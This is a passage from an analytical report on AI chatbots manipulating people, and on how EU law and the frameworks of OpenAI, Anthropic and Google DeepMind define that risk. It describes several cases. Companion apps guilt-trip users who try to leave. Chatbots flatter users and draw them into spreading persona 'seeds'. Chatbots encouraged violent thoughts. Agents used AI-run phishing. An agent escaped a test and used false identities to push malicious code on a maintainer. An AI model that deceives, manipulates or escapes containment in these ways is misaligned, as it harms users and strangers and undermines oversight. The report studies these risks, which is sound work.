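With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million, as the Australian Psychological Society calculated. Like a count of suicides among ChatGPT's users, these numbers include people who would have been affected without it, so they do not measure the harm it caused. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia. At that rate, about 2.4 million of those users would have it with or without ChatGPT, and schizophrenia is only one cause of psychosis.

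Detection is another difficulty. If 700 in every million users were in a crisis of this kind, a detector that caught 90% of them but also flagged one in every 1,000 other users would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false alarms but gives no error rates.

The chatbot's replies are a better guide to what it contributes. OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health and had software grade the answers. The earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the updated version in 92%. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Even so, 27% is a poor score for a product that people in crisis were already using. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the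 time, so the standard is not exact.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them, or whose families did. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Because the sample includes only people with reported harm, the study's figures do not describe ordinary use.

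### Saying goodbye to a companion

Anthropic and OpenAI sell general assistants. Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or lover, have a more obvious reason to keep people talking, because they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. The companies that make them have published much less than Anthropic and OpenAI, but outsiders can test the apps by trying to end a conversation.

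In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations on each app, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, the user sent a goodbye from a prepared list, and two of the researchers classified the reply. The abstract nevertheless describes these as "real farewells". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, had none.

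The researchers' definition is broad. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a polite human host might also say. Excluding those replies, about a quarter still used a stronger tactic, such as claiming that the chatbot existed only for the user or pretending to grab the user by the arm.

In three other collections of conversations with chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. If the same held for the five apps, roughly 4% to 9% of all their conversations would include a manipulative reply to a farewell. That is far above the rates of severe cases for Claude, but most of these replies are much milder than those cases.

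De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics prolong conversations. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, those who got a friendly farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages, while those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages, seemingly out of curiosity. Clingy and threatening replies also prolonged the chat, partly because people stayed to object.

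An extra minute and a half is a trivial loss, and three-quarters of the people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. This is a clear case of what the DeepMind researchers call process harm, with little outcome harm in a single session.

A smaller audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), found similar behaviour when the user said they were leaving for good. The researchers told characters on five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most characters responded with sadness or asked the user to justify the decision, and Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!" Rauh and colleagues note that these were single messages. They also found two features of Replika that come from the company's design rather than a language model: its subscription screens show the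 user's companion in the background, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it.

### Users who campaigned for their chatbots

In ordinary use, the closest case to people acting as an AI system's instruments appeared on Reddit in spring 2025. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes users who believed that their chatbot, nearly always GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a conscious being with its own name. These users began posting the chatbot's messages for it, and their earlier interests disappeared from their accounts. Lopez called the chatbots Spiral Personas because many of them wrote about spirals and "recursion" in a quasi-religious style.

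Some users then took on projects for the persona. Some shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or files that would let a persona continue on another company's model. Others founded online groups or campaigned for AI rights. Pairs of users sometimes pasted messages back and forth so that their chatbots could talk to each other, in one case in a code that neither user could read at a glance. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, an update that Lopez wrote in March 2026, quotes a user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots", and reports that about 30% of cases involved a project.

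The best-known campaign was for GPT-4o itself. When OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it within days. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. People who use a chatbot for all their letters would naturally use it for these too, so this is less sinister than it sounds.

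*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied what the campaigners wanted by having GPT-4o mini classify 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Users valued their relationship with the model, but they also argued that its replacement was inadequate and that OpenAI had handled the change badly. A creative professional quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) described losing GPT-4o without notice as a huge blow to business. These people were defending their own interests, so they were not instruments in this report's sense, even though the campaign also kept the model running.

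The users who spread seeds are a better fit, but how well they fit depends on what they would think on reflection. One reader told Lopez that "parasite" was the wrong word, because people who believe that a conscious being needs help are acting out of misguided altruism. The reader compared Lopez's account to describing Christians as carriers of an infectious text without mentioning what they believe. Lopez answered that an ant infected by a fungus might feel happy too. The reader is right that the users' beliefs explain their behaviour. But if the chatbot planted a false belief, an altruist who acts on it can still be the chatbot's instrument. The strongest cases are users who changed their minds, such as one who apologized on Reddit for every post and said that ChatGPT had been "straight up lying".

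Lopez's work is very weak evidence of how common this is. Lopez picked the accounts by hand from Reddit and a few other websites while looking for this pattern. The 30% is a share of those accounts, not of chatbot users, and nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and posted nothing. Public posts also rarely show who first suggested a project. Some of the common themes may have spread from user to user, since people were sharing prompts designed to produce them.

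Lopez reports that about half of the tracked accounts stopped posting such material after August 2025, and takes this as a sign that GPT-4o was largely responsible. Removing a suspected cause is a sensible test, but this one was messy because GPT-4o was back within days and stayed available until February 2026, though no longer as the default. From September, OpenAI was also switching some emotional conversations to other models. The posting may also have declined by itself, as online fads do.

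### Operators who want to deceive

The Anthropic study left out users with malicious aims, so its rates do not cover fraud or propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes fraud and propaganda operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included state propaganda institutions and criminals, and one case involved a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. The week-long WhatsApp experiment examined romance scams of this sort.

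One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, used AI to get officials to give up access to their email. AI agents chose and registered web addresses, set up the servers, sent phishing messages and watched for people who fell for them. The group mainly used device code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a real login page and unknowingly lets the attacker in. Anthropic says the campaign led to the theft of mail records from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office.

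The trick is older than these models and needs no special eloquence. AI added speed and labour, which supports the argument that a system can do damage by reaching many people instead of by persuading each of them better. The victims were also used to carry out the break-in, which required somebody to type in the code.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical, so they don't show how common such misuse is. It can also see only what people do with its own models, so its records don't cover criminals who run an open model on their own computers.

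## How companies and lawmakers define the risk

Anyone writing a rule against AI manipulation has to decide how bad the harm must be, how many people it must affect and whether a failed attempt counts. European lawmakers and the leading AI companies have made these decisions so differently that a conversation can break one rule without coming close to breaking another.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several practices, starting with the use of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people into harm. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness. The European Parliament pushed to add the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

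Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban applies only if four conditions hold at once:

1. Somebody puts the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
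4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to that person, another person or a group.

Harm to one person is enough for the ban to apply, and that person need not have taken part in the conversation. The Commission says the ban is meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends".

Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The Commission explains that a system may pick up manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because they earn good ratings in training on human feedback. Hinton also says that AI learns to manipulate from examples in its training data.

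The Commission does not treat manipulation as purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the company took proper steps to prevent serious harm. It takes a similar view of chatbots that make things up, as long as the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health. This exception could cover a lot of the harm in ordinary conversations, because much of it comes from sycophancy and confabulation, which no company sets out to build. A company that takes no steps to prevent harm is not protected. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellness chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water breaks the law, even though its maker only wanted people to be healthy.

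A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Regulators do not have to show that the technique weakened the person's ability to make an informed decision, because the law presumes that these people are less able to protect themselves. Loneliness, which romance scammers look for, does not count as such a situation because anybody can be lonely, but the Commission notes that the first ban may cover systems that exploit it.

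The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The maximum fine for breaking the bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are heavy, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

### Harm that counts and manipulation that doesn't

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that encourages suicide or violence against a minority, and one that sells fraudulent products. Bruises and passing discomfort normally don't count. Regulators should also consider how many people a system affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm can be reversed.

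In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission considers this lawful under the harm requirement because the discomfort is temporary and the users end up healthier. People who think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy would object that these users never agreed to the techniques.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They want developers to test for process harm as well, partly because developers can observe a model's behaviour before release, while the damage appears only afterwards. That is a good reason to test for manipulation but a weaker reason to ban it, because a law that punished every appeal to guilt would also cover much charity fundraising.

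The Commission also excludes lawful persuasion, which it describes as open about its aims and based on relevant and accurate information. The most persuasive systems in the political experiments fit this description poorly because they made many inaccurate claims. They would still probably not break the law, since shifting someone's view of a tax by some points is hard to describe as significant harm.

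### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law in the weeks before that date. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and leaves the manipulation bans unchanged.

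The older bans are vague compared with the new ones. Under the Act itself, a company breaks the new bans if its system is meant to produce such material, or if that is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. For manipulation, a similar test exists only in the Commission's non-binding guidelines, so a company accused of it has much more room to dispute the accusation.

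The amendment also makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of most products whose maker also built the underlying model. That should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Since August, chatbots in the EU have also had to tell users that they are machines, or their providers face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This rule would have done little in the American court cases, because Gavalas knew that he was talking to Gemini, and Wongbandue's chat already had an AI label, which the chatbot contradicted.

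The first reported enforcement under the Act concerned hacking. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after two incidents in which their agents broke into outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Such monitoring could also uncover manipulation.

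### Manipulation as a risk to whole societies

The AI Act also places duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows them one way to comply. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code.

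Signatories to the code must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over a model. The fourth is "harmful manipulation", which the code defines as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large numbers of people or at those who make high-stakes decisions. A model might do this through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

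Unlike Article 5, this definition leaves out cases like a pensioner losing her savings to a chatbot, but it includes persuasion that deceives nobody. A model that swung an election with accurate arguments could therefore count. The mention of high-stakes decision-makers is sensible, because a system trying to avoid being shut down would need to persuade only the few people who could shut it down.

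The code is stricter about how companies test their models than about which results are acceptable. Companies should try hard to bring out everything a model can do, give testers access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate time for a test for most risks. Each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk, and the code gives no score at which a model counts as too manipulative. A taskforce of signatories is still discussing how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation and spent part of a meeting on it, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

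### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm without added protections. In September 2025 the company added one for harmful manipulation and labelled it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts through its interactions with them, to the point where additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. The framework treats this as a misuse risk, meaning that the harmful aim comes from someone using the model.

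Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached the threshold. The nine experiments on policy, finance and health were a fuller version of the tests behind that report. In them, the model changed many opinions, especially about finance, but still fell below the threshold.

It is hard to see what experimental result would put a model above Google's threshold. The threshold concerns severe harm to society, but for ethical reasons the experiments measured only mild outcomes. Somebody at Google therefore has to judge what an odds ratio for an imaginary investment implies about the risk of severe harm. Results also differed between countries and subjects, so one overall score could hide the danger a model poses in one setting.

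The threshold also concerns only what a model can do, so a model that could manipulate expertly but almost never did would reach it, while one that clumsily guilt-tripped every user would not. This is reasonable if the worry is a propagandist with access to the model. It is a poor measure of harm in ordinary conversations, where how often a model misleads users matters more than how well it could do so on request.

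### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a stricter policy than its competitors. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four dangers, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models acting autonomously. The highest of its four risk levels described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at this kind of persuasion. If they are right, no model will get near that level.

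OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium, the second-lowest level. In one OpenAI test, models replied to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, and raters compared these replies with human ones. By early 2025, several models were more persuasive than 80% to 90% of the human writers.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The new version tracks an ability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

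Fortune reported criticism of the decision that month. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who researches technology and the media, said persuasion could be extremely dangerous to certain people, such as children or those who know little about AI.

Radsch's objection applies more to OpenAI's definition of severe harm than to its removal of persuasion from the list of tracked risks. A suicide or a ruined family would not meet a threshold of thousands of deaths, so keeping persuasion on the list would not have protected those victims. Later evidence makes the removal look worse. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026, shortly after the removal, that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. In OpenAI's favour, the effect on opinions had mostly faded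 within 5 to 10 months, which makes a sudden or irreversible catastrophe from persuasion alone less likely.

Under the framework, findings about persuasion can no longer delay a release. The conduct rules that replaced this safeguard cover smaller harms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. In the same month, the company added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for new models. The new test is much closer to what is at issue in the court cases than the old one, which measured how well a model argued on Reddit.

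### Anthropic and the International AI Safety Report

Anthropic has never set a persuasion threshold like the one OpenAI dropped. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, acknowledged the possible risks of highly persuasive models but said these risks were not well enough understood to include in the company's commitments. That was a fair description of the science at the time, but it is less accurate now.

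Anthropic relies instead on Claude's constitution, under which Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and accurate appeals to emotion. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, Anthropic wants it to take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test would catch secret flattery and hidden goals, but not open nagging like a teenager's. The honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere statements, so a requested persuasive essay or story does not break them.

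The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of some 30 governments, treats manipulation mainly as malicious use, in which people use AI to influence others. It covers the effects of chatbots on users' autonomy separately. The report sets no rules, but governments that use it as a guide may therefore think first of propagandists and scammers, and only later of chatbots that mislead their own users.

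### The definitions side by side

| Rule or source | Who does the manipulating | How bad the harm must be | Is one victim enough? | Do attempts count? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban (Article 5) | An AI system, with or without human intent | Significant | Yes | Yes, if significant harm was reasonably likely | A regulator examines each case |
| EU code of practice | A person using a model, or the model itself | Large enough to affect society | Only a high-stakes decision-maker | The ability counts | The company's own evaluations, usually with outside testers |
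| Google DeepMind's threshold | A person misusing a model | Severe scale | No | The ability counts | Experiments with people |
| OpenAI's framework since April 2025 | Not tracked | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | No | None for persuasion |
| OpenAI's usage policies | A customer | No minimum | Yes | Yes | OpenAI investigates misuse |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude | No minimum | Yes | Yes | No pass mark |
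| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Mostly people using AI | No minimum | Yes | It reviews evidence on both | Published research |

### Would the rules reach the journey to Miami airport?

Gavalas lived in Florida, so EU law did not protect him when he drove to the cargo hub with knives to meet a truck that Gemini had allegedly invented. But Google also offers Gemini in the EU, where the same conversations could have taken place.

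If his father's account is right, most of Article 5's conditions hold. Gemini gave Gavalas false information, and he acted on it in ways he otherwise would not have. He died, and a driver might have died too. The Commission's examples of significant harm include suicide and violence against others.

Google's best defence would be that the deception was incidental and that it had taken precautions, since Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline and sometimes said that the story was fiction. Google could also point out that his marriage was ending, because the Commission excludes harm from outside events a company could not foresee, such as trouble in a person's private life. The 38 warning flags that his father alleges would badly weaken both arguments, because a company whose systems keep flagging a user can foresee that he is in danger.

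Google could also argue that an average person would not have believed the story. Regulators normally consider how a technique would affect the average member of the group it targets, but the Commission allows them to consider the particular individual when the manipulation is highly personal. Two months of private conversation with one man surely meets that condition. Article 5 would probably apply if a regulator could prove the facts, though in autumn 2025 nobody yet had the power to enforce it.

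Gavalas's journey would not meet the thresholds based on large-scale harm. It was also not harmful manipulation under the code of practice, which limits that term to the manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. However, the code lists public mental health among the wider risks that companies should consider, and many similar cases might count there.

Anthropic's constitution would cover the Gavalas case if Claude had sent the messages. A chatbot may play a character in a story the user asked for, but Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing, and Gemini allegedly said no.

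### Would they reach the pressure on the maintainer?

The lies Mythos 5 told to get malicious code into a public project closely match the wording of Article 5. The agent used false identities, which is a deceptive technique. The Commission accepts that the system itself can have the aim of distorting behaviour, so it would not matter that nobody at AISI wanted the maintainer deceived. The likely victims were people who would have installed the program, and the ban covers harm to people other than the person deceived.

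However, the maintainer refused, and the Act describes techniques that cause people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission reads this broadly and requires only that the effect was likely. A court might be stricter, especially since the Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly.

The larger obstacle is that all this happened during a test. Lawyers told reporters that the AI Act doesn't cover testing because of its research exemption, according to The Next Web. They were talking about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, but the argument applies here too. It would be strange to fine a company heavily for a chatbot that deceives a customer but not for an agent that escapes a test and deceives a stranger. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but courts have yet to decide whether it still applies when an experiment affects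 people outside.

The code of practice avoids this difficulty because it covers a model's whole life, including its development. But a volunteer who maintains software is probably not a high-stakes decision-maker, so the incident fits better under loss of control, for which the code lists deception as a possible cause. DeepMind's manipulation threshold would not cover the incident either, since no person was misusing the model, and DeepMind's framework deals with disobedient models separately. OpenAI's framework could cover it only as a cyberattack.

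Anthropic's constitution clearly forbids what the agent did, however small the harm and even in a test. It is also the hardest of these rules for outsiders to enforce, because Anthropic writes it, trains the model on it and decides what to do when the model breaks it.
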